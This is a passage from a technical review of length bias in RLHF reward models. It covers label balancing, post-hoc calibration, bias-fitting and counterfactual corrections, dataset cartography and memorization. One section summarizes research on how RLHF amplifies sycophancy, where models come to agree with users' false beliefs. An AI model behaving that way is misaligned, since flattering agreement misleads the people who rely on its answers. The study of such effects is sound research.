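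These results don't contradict the 2023 experiments, since length can be enough to produce a gain without being necessary for one. The newer runs also used a stronger reward model and stronger starting models, so the models could presumably learn more than length from the reward. Neither study includes a length-only reward in its main comparisons, so it is unclear how much of the gain such a reward would produce today.

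The scores also don't rule out reliance on other cues, because language models judged most of these benchmarks and may reward formatting or tone. In Weng and colleagues' tests, ordinary reinforcement learning raised GLM-4.7-Flash from 47.5 to 80.6 on creative writing but lowered it from 53.0 to 40.1 on IFBench, a test of instruction following. A general improvement should not make a model so much worse at following instructions.

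### When language-model training does the exaggerating

A reward model that reproduces its labels exactly can still lead to a language model that greatly overuses a cue, as in the earlier calculation with a 0.23-point advantage for long answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens. The paper is about agreement with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any cue.

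Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer has the cue and 0 otherwise, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the KL penalty. If training reaches its ideal result, the share of answers with the cue changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{start}}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{start}}}\!\left(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{start}}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}.$$

The cue spreads if, among the starting model's own answers, it goes together with a high value of $e^{r/\beta}$. When the penalty is strong and training changes little, this simplifies to a comparison of averages. If a share $p$ of the starting model's answers have the cue, and $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards with and without it, the change is approximately

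$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0).$$

This mean-gap condition can hold even if the reward model exaggerates nothing. Shapira and colleagues prove that if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, the gap $\bar r_1 - \bar r_0$ equals the average log-odds with which people prefer an answer with the cue to one without it. If that average is positive, weak optimization makes the cue more common, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the effect larger.

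Long answers can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose 90% of long answers beat short ones 60% of the time, and the other 10% ramble and win only 1% of the time. Long answers win 54.1% overall, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so gentle training against a perfect reward model would make them rarer. Length agreement alone therefore can't predict whether training will make answers longer or shorter.

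Whether training makes answers longer or shorter can also depend on its strength. Suppose half of all answers are long and score 1, while 95% of the short answers score 0 and 5% score 3. Long answers have the higher average score, and training with $\beta = 1$ raises their share to 58%. Stronger training, with $\beta = 1/3$, lowers their share to 5% because the few short answers that score 3 receive most of the weight.

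Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, not on the distance between their scores. Two reward models that rank answers purely by length will pick the same answers, even if one scores a long answer 0.23 points above a short one and the other scores it 5 points above. An increase in length under best-of-n sampling therefore can't show that a reward model gives length too many points.

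Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous one. For each prompt, they sampled 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with three open reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward. When they applied best-of-n sampling to a different language model, agreement increased with n on those prompts and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

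Different instructions produced the agreeing and correcting answers, and the researchers did not control for length or style, so the reward gap may partly reflect tone. They also did not compare the gap with the preferences of the people who labeled the training data. The experiment supports the link between a reward gap and a change in behavior, but it does not show whether the reward models exaggerated the labelers' preference.

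### The same reward model, different lengths

In Singhal and colleagues' other PPO runs, answer length depended heavily on how this last stage was set up. On WebGPT, tripling the KL penalty with the same reward model cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 120, close to the starting model's 100. The judges preferred standard PPO's answers to these 55% of the time. Rescaling the rewards during training, by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation, gave an average of 128 tokens, and the judges were almost evenly split between these answers and standard PPO's. About 100 of the tokens that standard PPO added therefore brought no benefit the judges could detect.

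Results on the other datasets are less clear. Tripling the penalty hardly changed length on Stack Exchange or RLCD, and the judges preferred standard PPO to both modified versions. Singhal and colleagues also tried balancing the training pairs by length. They conclude that reward models are the main source of the length problem, because the share of the gain not explained by length stayed low on WebGPT and RLCD however they adjusted PPO. The reward model seems to push the language model toward longer outputs, and PPO's settings can strongly affect how much longer they get.

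Another of their experiments supports this division. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, where a short refusal is often the better answer, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length. PPO against this reward did not lengthen the answers.

Reinforcement learning can also increase a cue that the reward doesn't favor. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its reasoning models, describes rapid growth in length during RLHF, mostly in the model's reasoning, although the reward model scored only the final answer. Chang and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen models with BLEU as the reward. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the 3-billion-parameter model 52%, though both rarely used the word before. Fewer than 1% of the reference answers contain it, so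 BLEU offered little reward for using it. Chang and colleagues think training probably amplified a slight tendency from Qwen's pretraining.

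## Does balancing the data or correcting the score remove the reliance on length?

Balancing the training pairs so that longer answers are preferred half the time removed the correlation between length and reward on two of three datasets and barely changed it on the third. It also lowered accuracy on all three. Later methods correct the score itself and can bring the correlation close to zero. Whether the corrected reward model scores better or worse on a test depends largely on how often the longer answer is the right one in that test.

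### Balancing the pairs

Singhal and colleagues sorted their preference pairs into 10-token-wide bins by how much longer or shorter the winner was than the loser. For each length difference, they matched the number of pairs where the longer answer won to the number where the shorter one won, discarding the excess at random. For example, if 600 winners were about 20 tokens longer than the losers and 400 were about 20 tokens shorter, they would discard 200 of the 600. Afterwards, the longer answer wins half the time at every length difference. Given how often longer answers win, balancing discards at least 11% of the WebGPT pairs, 19% of the Stack Exchange pairs and 26% of the RLCD pairs.

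The researchers trained new reward models on the remaining pairs and tested them on their usual held-out sets. The table gives accuracy, then length correlation. It also includes another remedy, adding pairs with mismatched prompts to the training data.

| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
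| Mismatched prompts added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |

On WebGPT, the balanced model did little better than guessing, with 52.6% accuracy on about 1,600 test pairs, only two standard errors above 50%. This fits the earlier sign that the ordinary model had learned little besides length. The balanced model did not pick up whatever else the ordinary model had learned. Perhaps the ordinary model had learned which questions call for a long answer, which is still information about length, or perhaps the other signals were too faint to learn in one or two passes over fewer than 16,000 pairs.

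The reward model trained on balanced Stack Exchange data learned something other than length, as its accuracy stayed at 61.9%. PPO against this model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model and 257 for ordinary PPO. The simulated judges still preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time. Such judges tend to favor longer answers, so this is probably a real improvement. Singhal and colleagues don't report this comparison for the balanced WebGPT model, presumably because PPO failed to raise its reward, as happened with several other changes they tried.

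### Balancing also removes deserved credit

Take all pairs with a given length gap, and let $a$ be the share in which the longer answer wins. If $a$ is more than half, balancing keeps every pair that the shorter answer won and a fraction $(1-a)/a$ of the pairs that the longer answer won. Now take one kind of pair with that gap, for which the odds that people prefer the longer answer are $e^{m}$. Balancing multiplies those odds by $(1-a)/a$, so the margin that best fits the remaining labels is

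$$m_{\text{balanced}} = m - \log\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The correction subtracts the same amount for every pair with the same length gap, whatever made the longer answer win. Based on the overall share of pairs in which the longer answer won, that amount is about 0.23 points for WebGPT, 0.39 for Stack Exchange and 0.54 for RLCD.

Balancing is the right correction only for a reward model that detects nothing but length. In the earlier example, labelers care only about the date of a battle, which longer answers get right more often. Balancing moves a length-only model's margin from 0.23 to 0, which matches the labelers' indifference to padding. A model that can check dates should give two correct answers a margin of 0, but balancing moves that margin to −0.23, so the model penalizes length even though the labelers did not. This may partly explain the slightly negative correlations on WebGPT and Stack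 Exchange.

### Why length survived on RLCD

The reward model trained on balanced RLCD data gave scores that still had a 0.62 correlation with length, although longer answers no longer won more often in that data. Under the moment-matching condition, a model trained to its optimum would give the longer answer in those balanced pairs a 50% chance of winning on average. So either training stopped short of the optimum, or the correlation comes from differences between the training pairs and the new answers from the starting model that Singhal and colleagues used to measure it.

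The most likely explanation is that the reward model learned features of helpful answers that tend to come with length in those fresh samples. Many of RLCD's losing answers are deliberately unhelpful, so the balanced data contain plenty of long, unhelpful answers. The starting model probably writes few of those. Its long answers often contain more advice, and a reward model that favors advice will score them higher even if it gives length no weight. The balanced model's accuracy of 73.1%, ten points above the always-longer rule, shows that it learned a lot besides length.

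In the balanced data, the pairs won by the shorter answer may also be harder to learn from, because a concise winner may be harder to tell from a rambling loser than a detailed winner is from a curt one. The model would then quickly learn what makes long winners good but learn little about short ones. If trained to the optimum, it would offset this by learning a penalty on length. But Singhal and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising. If longer answers still won more often in those pairs, this rule favored a model that used length.

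Associations within topics are a weaker explanation. In a dataset that is balanced overall, longer answers can still win most requests for advice if they lose most of the small talk, and a reward model could learn both patterns. But the correlation is an average over prompts. Even if it were 0.9 for advice and −0.9 for small talk, advice would have to make up 84% of the prompts for the average to be 0.62. Shorter answers would then have to win often enough in the remaining 16% to offset the longer winners in the advice.

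Singhal and colleagues did not test these explanations. One could test whether the model still rewards length itself by padding the sampled answers without adding content and checking whether their scores rise. PPO against the balanced RLCD model lengthened the answers from 59 tokens to 82, but that would happen under any of the three explanations.

### Making the reward model read the prompt

A reward model's choice between two answers can depend surprisingly little on the question. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, trained six reward models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with human rankings. They then replaced every test prompt with an empty one, or with a prompt from another pair. The models made the same choice in over 85% of cases, and their accuracy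 changed by at most about five percentage points, sometimes upward. This doesn't prove that they relied on length, since clear writing can be recognized without knowing the question. But cues that require no understanding of the question could explain many of their choices.

Singhal and colleagues tried to reduce the reliance on length by adding mismatched pairs to the training data. They paired an answer that had lost its original comparison with an answer that had won for a different prompt, and labeled the first one the winner. Only its relevance to the prompt justified that label. Enlarging the training data by 25% with these pairs cut the correlation between score and length by a third to a half. Accuracy rose slightly on two datasets and stayed the same on the third. Their other changes to the training data, including training only on the pairs that an earlier model was least sure about,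 either failed to reduce the correlation or lowered accuracy.

The added pairs partly correct for length, because their rejected answers were preferred in other pairs and so tend to be longer. On WebGPT, this could lower length agreement from 55.7% to 53.4% at most, which is unlikely to halve the correlation between score and length. More likely, the score now also varies with relevance, which lowers the correlation even if each extra token still raises the score as much as before.

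Results from the language models trained against these scores suggest that this is at least part of what happened. On WebGPT, answers averaged 139 tokens instead of 230, and the judges were evenly split between the two versions. On Stack Exchange, answers were the same length as under ordinary PPO, and the judges preferred the new version 58% of the time. On RLCD, answers averaged 112 tokens, compared with 94 under ordinary PPO, even though the length correlation had fallen from 0.67 to 0.43, and the judges preferred ordinary PPO 56% of the time.

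### What should removing length cost?

In principle, accuracy can show whether a reward model relies too much on length. Removing its reliance on length should lower accuracy on natural pairs if the model gives length the weight that best predicts people's choices, and raise accuracy if it gives length far too much weight.

In practice, the effect of ignoring length on accuracy is hard to detect. Suppose longer answers win 58% of pairs, and a calibrated model picks the preferred answer about 70% of the time because its other evidence shifts the margin by normally distributed amounts. Length changes this model's pick only when the two answers are otherwise close, so ignoring length would lower its accuracy by only about 1.3 points. A test of a few thousand pairs could easily miss that difference.

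The composition of the test matters much more. The table compares four corrections, each on its own test. ODIN, a 2024 method that several later studies use for comparison, trains one network with two output layers. One layer is trained to follow length, and the other is trained to have no linear correlation with it. ODIN uses the second layer's output as the score.

| Correction | Test | Longer answer is right | Ordinary model | ODIN | Corrected model |
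|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear fitting | Anthropic's dialogues | 58% | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.8% |
| Response-conditioned training | Rewritten OpenAssistant pairs | 50% | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% |
| Post-hoc calibration | RewardBench | about 40% | – | – | 2.9 points higher |
| Counterfactual pairs | Chatbot Arena pairs won by the shorter answer | 0% | 24.9% | 46.3% | 49.3% |

Removing the effect of length improves accuracy when the shorter answer is usually right, but not when the longer one is. The balanced models of Singhal and colleagues fit this pattern, losing accuracy on tests where longer answers won 56–63% of the time. Only a test where longer answers win 50% of the time, like the rewritten OpenAssistant pairs, gives no advantage to a preference for long or short answers.

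### Subtracting length after training

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* corrects a reward model's scores without new training. It fits a smooth curve of score against length to a batch of scored answers, then subtracts the curve from the scores, leaving the part that length doesn't predict. The curve comes from locally weighted regression, which fits a separate line around each length and gives answers of similar length more weight. Across 33 open reward models, the average absolute rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

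The method assumes that true quality does not depend on length on average, so, like balancing, it also removes credit that longer answers deserve. The average gain of 2.9 points on RewardBench is not a test of this assumption, because always picking the shorter answer scores 60% there and 90% on the Chat Hard section. Subtracting 1.4 times the estimated curve, which made the scores favor short answers, raised the gain slightly to 3.1 points.

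The researchers picked eight reward models for their strong length preference and used them to rank chatbots by their answers to 805 instructions. They then compared each ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena's voters. Calibrating the scores to remove the effect of length raised the rank correlation for six of the eight models, including FsfairX, where it rose from 0.91 to 0.95. For the other two it fell, in one case from 0.87 to 0.82. Arena voters reward length to some extent, so a method that removes all of its effect should sometimes overcorrect.

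### Training the score to ignore length

ODIN removes only a linear relation between length and score, but the relation can be curved. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* first trains an ordinary reward model, then trains a small network to predict its scores from length alone. The predicted scores rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, sometimes dipping slightly for longer answers. In the last stage, the reward model continues to learn from preference pairs but is also penalized for any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The two models train alternately, eight steps at a time, so that the small network can be updated as the bias changes.

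Overall accuracy hardly moved, but this hides a large shift within the test:

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

A faithful model should not be equally accurate on both halves, although the researchers take the more even accuracy as a sign that the model has given up a shortcut. When longer answers win 58% of the time, a calibrated model picks the longer one in somewhat more than 58% of pairs, because always picking the likelier answer exaggerates the probabilities. Under the same assumptions as before, it would pick the longer answer in about 63% of pairs at 70% accuracy and 65% at 67% accuracy. The published figures imply that the Qwen model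 picked the longer answer in 65% of pairs before the correction and 57% after it, and the Gemma model in 69% before and 54% after. Judged against the labels, the models therefore relied on length slightly too much before the correction and too little after it. Errors of this size in either direction reduce accuracy only a little, which would explain why the overall figures barely changed.

### A second model to absorb length

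*Loose lips sink ships* trains two models together, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 560 million, so that their combined score predicts the labels. The small model learns faster, and random noise added to its input obscures the meaning but leaves length easy to detect. The small model is meant to learn the preference for length so that the large one doesn't. Only the large model then serves as the reward model.

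The correlation between score and length fell modestly for all three language models tested, from 0.39 to 0.30, from 0.28 to 0.22 and from 0.18 to 0.15. Accuracy for one of them rose from 66.9% to about 67.5%. The modest reduction is not surprising, because the loss depends only on the combined score of the large and small models. The fit is just as good if each learns half of the length preference as if the small model learns all of it. The small model can also absorb other simple cues, and some of those may be signs of quality.

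### Adding pairs that isolate length

Cai and colleagues try to teach the reward model about length instead of hiding length from it. They add comparisons in which the answer stays the same and the prompt changes. A winning answer of 200 words, for example, should score higher for the original question than for the same question with a request to use at most 50 words. A losing answer should score higher when the question includes a length request that it meets than when the question includes none. Because both sides of each comparison have the same answer, a general preference for long answers can't help, and the model has to compare the answer's length with what the user asked for.

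To test for length bias, GPT-4o rewrote each held-out pair twice, once to make the winner longer and once to make it shorter. Ordinary reward models scored 54–61% on these pairs and ODIN scored 56–68%, while the new models scored 70–73%. A model can't score well on both versions just by switching its preference from long answers to short ones, so this is the best evidence here that reward models can become more accurate by no longer relying on length. The evidence is weaker because people judged the original answers, not the rewritten ones. It is also unclear why comparing prompts should make a model better at comparing answers. Removing either kind of added comparison lowered accuracy nearly to the ordinary model's level.

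Like Bharadwaj and colleagues' repair, *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* uses rewritten answers for training. The researchers started with about 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won and used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the answers at other lengths with the same content. They then checked whether a reward model's preference reversed when the lengths matched. For 47% of the pairs, it reversed in more than half of the comparisons, and the researchers attributed the original preference to length. In those pairs, they labeled the originally rejected answer as better than the shortened winner and trained on the result. They also added pairs of equally long answers in which one was a degraded version of the other.

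The new labels come from cases where a reward model reversed its preference, and no person compared the shortened winner with the loser. If people preferred the long answer for its detail, and the rewriting lost some of that detail, the new label may be right for the rewritten pair but is little evidence of why people chose the original.

The correction raised a weak 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3% on Chatbot Arena pairs in which a clearly shorter answer had won. Its average on the first version of RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. The correction removed the model's preference for length, but the corrected model scored about the same as guessing, which would get 50% on both tests.

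### Language models trained on corrected scores

The corrections also need to be tested in language-model training. The table shows answer length and win rate for language models trained on ordinary and corrected scores. Lengths are in tokens for nonlinear fitting, in characters for post-hoc calibration, and as the studies report them for the other two. Win rates can be compared only within a row because the opponents differ between rows. A language model judged every comparison.

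| Correction and training method | Length, ordinary | Length, corrected | Win rate, ordinary | Win rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc calibration, DPO | 2,404 | 1,867 | 41.8% | 51.4% |
| Nonlinear fitting, DPO | 254 | 174 | 58.6% | 62.2% |
| Counterfactual pairs, PPO | 2,048 | 1,118 | 19.0% | 37.2% |
| Response-conditioned training, PPO | 597 | 277 | 40.3% | 49.3% |

All four corrections shortened the answers and raised the win rate. But the first three rows use AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which favors shorter answers if they are otherwise as good. Without that adjustment, the gain from counterfactual pairs shrinks from 18 points to 4, with the win rate rising from 28.5% to 32.6%. Any gain is odd, given that the reward model was close to guessing in its own tests. Perhaps it had learned to score padded answers lower, which those tests hardly measure.

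In the last row, the opponent is the starting model. Even the model trained with the corrected reward won slightly less than half the time, so reinforcement learning did not clearly improve it. The correction mostly undid the damage caused by the ordinary reward model. In the calibration study, DPO with the ordinary scores lowered the average over eight standard benchmarks from 62.7 to 60.5, and DPO with calibrated scores recovered about two thirds of that loss.

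ODIN's results differ widely between studies. Cai and colleagues found that it raised the win rate from 40.3% to 45.0%. In the counterfactual study, a language model trained with ODIN won 12.2% of length-controlled comparisons, a lower rate than that of a model trained with the ordinary reward model. The two teams used different base models and training setups, so a method's advantage in one study may not carry over to another.

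Of these studies, only *Loose lips sink ships* uses human judges to compare the trained language models. The judges preferred the model trained with the corrected reward to the one trained with ordinary PPO 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half. On one set of test prompts, the corrected model's answers were also shorter, at 586 tokens against 689. The researchers say that people judged only a limited number of answers.

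## Is length learned from easy comparisons or from ambiguous ones?

Reward models seem to learn to favor length from both easy and ambiguous comparisons. Their scores follow length most closely on pairs that they score with confidence, which suggests that they learn it from easy comparisons. But when Singhal and colleagues trained new reward models only on pairs that an earlier model was unsure about, the scores still correlated with length, almost as strongly as before on one dataset and a little over half as strongly on another. If the preference came only from a small set of easy pairs, developers could delete them, but they can't delete every pair whose label carries little information about quality.

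### Mapping the training pairs

Dataset cartography sorts training examples by how a model handles them during training. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) introduced the method for classifiers, which assign texts to categories. After each epoch (one pass over the training data), researchers record the probability the model gives to each example's assigned label. The average of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and how much they fluctuate is its variability. Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, and those with high variability are ambiguous. According to *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), easy examples are usually the most common, and hard ones often have wrong labels.

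Singhal and colleagues adapted the method to preference pairs by recording margins instead of probabilities. If $m_{ie}$ is the winner's score minus the loser's for pair $i$ after epoch $e$, the map plots each pair by its mean margin and variance over $E$ epochs:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e} m_{ie}, \qquad v_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e} (m_{ie} - c_i)^2.$$

A large positive $c_i$ means that the model consistently scored the winner higher, and a large negative one means that it confidently scored the loser higher. Singhal and colleagues trained for five epochs to make these statistics less noisy, although they trained their working reward models for only one or two.

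Most pairs had mean margins close to zero, so the reward models had learned little about them even after several passes over the data. On WebGPT, the pairs were spread almost symmetrically around zero. On Stack Exchange and RLCD, the pairs whose margins moved most during training tended to end with the preferred response scored higher. Singhal and colleagues conclude that a strong length bias is a symptom of failing to learn clear features from most of the data. The WebGPT model fits this conclusion, since it had low accuracy and a high length correlation.

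The model's margins on the pairs near zero barely moved, so these pairs are not ambiguous in the sense used in dataset cartography. They need not be ambiguous to people either, because a labeler may have chosen one answer for a clear reason that the model never learned.

### Confident scores follow length, even in a calibrated model

Singhal and colleagues also grouped the pairs by mean margin and found that length agreement rose steadily with the margin. The answer the model strongly favored was usually the longer one, whether it was the winner or the loser, so most of the model's confident errors came from favoring longer answers.

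A model that exaggerates nothing would produce the same pattern, so this is not strong evidence of exaggeration. Suppose a reward model is perfectly calibrated and its margin for the longer answer over the shorter one is normally distributed across pairs, with mean $\mu = 0.245$ and standard deviation $s = 0.6$. Longer answers then win 55.7% of the time, as in WebGPT, and the model picks the winner about 62% of the time, close to the real model's 61.5%.

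Now take the pairs in which the winner leads by a margin $c$. In some of them the longer answer was ahead by $c$ and won, and in the rest the shorter answer was ahead by $c$ and won. A calibrated model's favorite wins with probability $\sigma(c)$ in both cases, so this factor cancels. Length agreement then depends only on how often the model gives the longer answer a lead of $c$ rather than a deficit of $c$:

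$$\text{length agreement at } c = \frac{f(c)}{f(c)+f(-c)} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{2\mu c}{s^2}\right),$$

where $f$ is the density of the longer answer's margin. With the numbers above, length agreement is 50% at a margin of 0, 66% at 0.5 and 80% at 1. At a margin of −1, where the model confidently picked the wrong answer, it is 20%, which means that the losing answer was the longer one in four errors out of five.

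The pattern therefore shows that the reward model uses length, which the length correlation had already shown. More confident errors than the model's margins imply would be evidence of exaggeration. When a calibrated model favors an answer by one point, it is wrong 27% of the time, and a model that gives length too many points is wrong more often at that margin. The errors have to be counted on pairs the model has not trained on, because memorizing labels removes errors from the training pairs.

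### Training on the undecided pairs

Singhal and colleagues suspected that a set of easy pairs might be corrupting the reward models, so they removed the pairs with extreme mean margins and trained new models on the middle half. The table compares the new models with the ordinary reward models.

| Measure | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length correlation, all pairs | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
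| Length correlation, middle half | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, middle half | 58.8% | 59.5% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |

On WebGPT, a second model trained only on the pairs that were uninformative to the first model followed length almost as closely. On Stack Exchange, removing the confident pairs reduced the correlation with length by 0.24, but it also reduced accuracy by more than ten points, leaving the model no better than always picking the longer answer. The confident pairs there apparently accounted for much of the model's preference for length and most of its ability to judge quality. On RLCD, removing them reduced the correlation and accuracy only slightly.

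The WebGPT result is surprising because dropping the comparisons with extreme margins should remove most of the labels' preference for longer answers. In the calibrated example, longer answers win only 51% of the comparisons in the half with the smallest margins, so the selection works much like balancing the data by length. Yet the WebGPT correlation fell to −0.13 with explicit balancing and was still 0.67 after this selection. This may be because a 51% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of 0.04 points, which is enough for a high correlation if little else affects the score. The real selection may also have left more of the length preference in place than the example suggests. Either way, we can't tell from the correlation whether the reward model learned an exaggerated length preference from the undecided pairs or an accurate but tiny one.

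The experiment also lacks a reward model trained on a random half of the pairs, so some of the lost accuracy and some of the change in the correlations may come from having less data. Language models trained with PPO on the new scores did no better than those trained with ordinary PPO. The simulated judges preferred the new models' answers to ordinary PPO's 44% of the time on WebGPT and Stack Exchange and 50% on RLCD, where the answers were about as long as before (97 tokens against 94).

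Two further experiments on the RLCD data support the same conclusion. When Singhal and colleagues removed the middle of the map and trained on the rest, the new map had a similar shape. When they removed the easy pairs at the top, the remaining pairs clustered more tightly around zero, and the map resembled WebGPT's. They suggest that removing easy pairs makes the problem worse because the model loses the clearest examples of features other than length. However, the maps show margins, not length, so this is an interpretation of their shape.

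### Why uninformative labels can still teach length

Random labels do not by themselves favor length. If half of all labels were coin flips, a 55.7% win rate for longer answers would fall to 52.9%, and a 70% win rate for answers with the right date would fall to 60%. An ideal fit would give both cues less weight.

Label noise hides evidence about quality more easily than evidence about length, because length differs in nearly every pair, whereas any particular kind of quality matters in only a few. Suppose that 18,000 pairs, about the size of the WebGPT training set, all differ in length, but only 100 of them are decided by whether a date is correct. Without noise, longer answers win about 2,050 more comparisons than they lose, roughly 15 times the typical chance fluctuation of 134. Answers with the right date win 40 more than they lose, four times the chance fluctuation of 10. When half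 the labels are coin flips, the ratio for length falls to about 8 and the ratio for dates to 2. The effect of length is still clear, but the effect of dates is now hard to distinguish from chance. A reward model may then follow length closely because it has learned no other reliable cue, even though length deserves less weight than it did without noise.

Much of the disagreement between people isn't random, though. Zhang and colleagues examined cases where annotators disagreed and found that factual errors and garbled answers played a part in only 14% of those from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2, well below the figures for verbosity. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators strongly preferred opposite answers. If people want different amounts of detail, their labels conflict about length, and a reward model that gives each answer the same score for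 everyone learns only the average preference.

Majority voting can increase the preference for longer answers before training starts. If each of five annotators independently picks the longer answer 55.7% of the time, the majority picks it 60.6% of the time. A model that matched these majority labels would therefore favor length more than the individual annotators do.

Zhang and colleagues tried to preserve disagreement by training on every annotator's vote and having the reward model predict a distribution of rewards for each answer, whose spread reflects how much people differ. This raised the AUROC for telling divided pairs from agreed ones by 0.16 over ordinary reward models. Here, AUROC is the chance that a random divided pair is ranked as more divided than a random agreed pair, so 0.5 is guessing. They did not test whether this also reduces reliance on length.

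Some labels wrongly favor longer answers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, looked for pairs in UltraFeedback whose GPT-4 labels disagreed with another measure of quality, the similarity of each answer to one written by GPT-4o. One prompt asked only for the name of the singer of a song in the film *Overboard*. GPT-4 scored the correct two-word answer, "LaVern Baker", below two wrong answers that ran on into unrelated questions. This is a single illustrative case, but a reward model that accurately fit enough labels like it would learn to favor length.

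Lee and colleagues also drew their own map, placing each prompt by the average quality of its answers and by how much their quality varies. They used it to choose training data for language models, not reward models. They trained Llama 3 8B with SimPO, a variant of DPO that divides an answer's log-probability by its length. The model won 25.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons when trained on the third of the data in which the answers were all good and similar in quality, against 17.5% with all the data and 4.2% with the third in which quality varied most. With ordinary DPO, training on that first third worked about as well as training on all the data. Close comparisons can thus be very useful for training, but Lee and colleagues don't report answer lengths or adjust win rates for length, so part of the gain could come from longer answers.

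### What a reward model memorizes

A map of margins during training can't separate what a reward model has learned in general from what it has memorized about particular pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues separate the two with counterfactual memorization, the difference that training on a pair makes to the model's prediction for that pair:

$$\text{CM}_i = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_i^+ \succ y_i^-) \mid i \text{ in training data}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_i^+ \succ y_i^-) \mid i \text{ held out}\big].$$

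If models trained on a pair give the preferred response a 90% chance on average, and models not trained on it give 35%, the pair's counterfactual memorization is 55 percentage points, and the models get it right by memorizing it. If the two averages are 95% and 93%, the models could predict the label without training on the pair. The difference would also be near zero for a pair that the models get wrong either way, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analyze the two averages separately.

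The researchers trained 25 reward models on different subsets of each dataset because estimating the averages takes many models. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 people in 38 countries, who rated answers from 21 chatbots on a scale from 1 to 100. Community Alignment (COMMUNITY) has about 137,000 pairs in the subset the researchers used, from people in India and the United States who picked the best of four answers by a single chatbot. Only PRISM therefore records how strongly a person preferred one answer to another.

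The researchers trained the reward models from the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They wanted to study memorization, so they trained for three epochs, although accuracy on unseen pairs was highest after one. By the end, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. To check their results, they repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, holding out each pair twice instead of five times. The larger model memorized slightly more, but its estimates correlated strongly with the smaller model's, and the same features mattered. Models with tens of billions of parameters might behave differently.

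The models memorized pairs on which the person had a strong preference. On PRISM, the probability they gave to the preferred response rose steadily with the gap between the person's two ratings for pairs seen in training, but for unseen pairs it hardly depended on that gap except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because an ideal reward model would predict the obvious cases from general rules and memorize only the difficult ones.

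On PRISM, part of this result may come from the training loss, to which the researchers added a margin term like Llama 2's for strong preferences. When the winner of a pair already leads by 1 point, the ordinary loss pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.27, but adding a required margin of 1 raises that to 0.5. This makes the model fit pairs with strong preferences hardest. The formula in their appendix adds the term instead of subtracting it, which would have the opposite effect, but this is probably a typo, since they say they follow Llama 2.

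COMMUNITY's loss has no such term, and strength of preference still predicted memorization there. But the researchers had to estimate strength from how often different people chose the same answer to a shared prompt, and agreement itself limits how much a reward model can memorize. The model's input includes the texts but not who chose between them. If two people choose opposite answers from the same pair, the probabilities it gives their two labels add to 100%, so they average 50% however long it trains, and it can fully memorize only the pairs on which people agree.

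In PRISM, which chatbot had written each answer was the strongest predictor of the results. The models learned to favor some chatbots' styles, and when people preferred a disfavored chatbot's answer, the models did much worse on unseen pairs than on seen ones. Verhoeven and colleagues count this as a dataset artifact. Favoring those styles may be partly a sensible inference, because the models ranked the chatbots much as people did (a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85), and an answer in a good chatbot's style is more likely to be good. It becomes a problem when a weak answer imitates that style.

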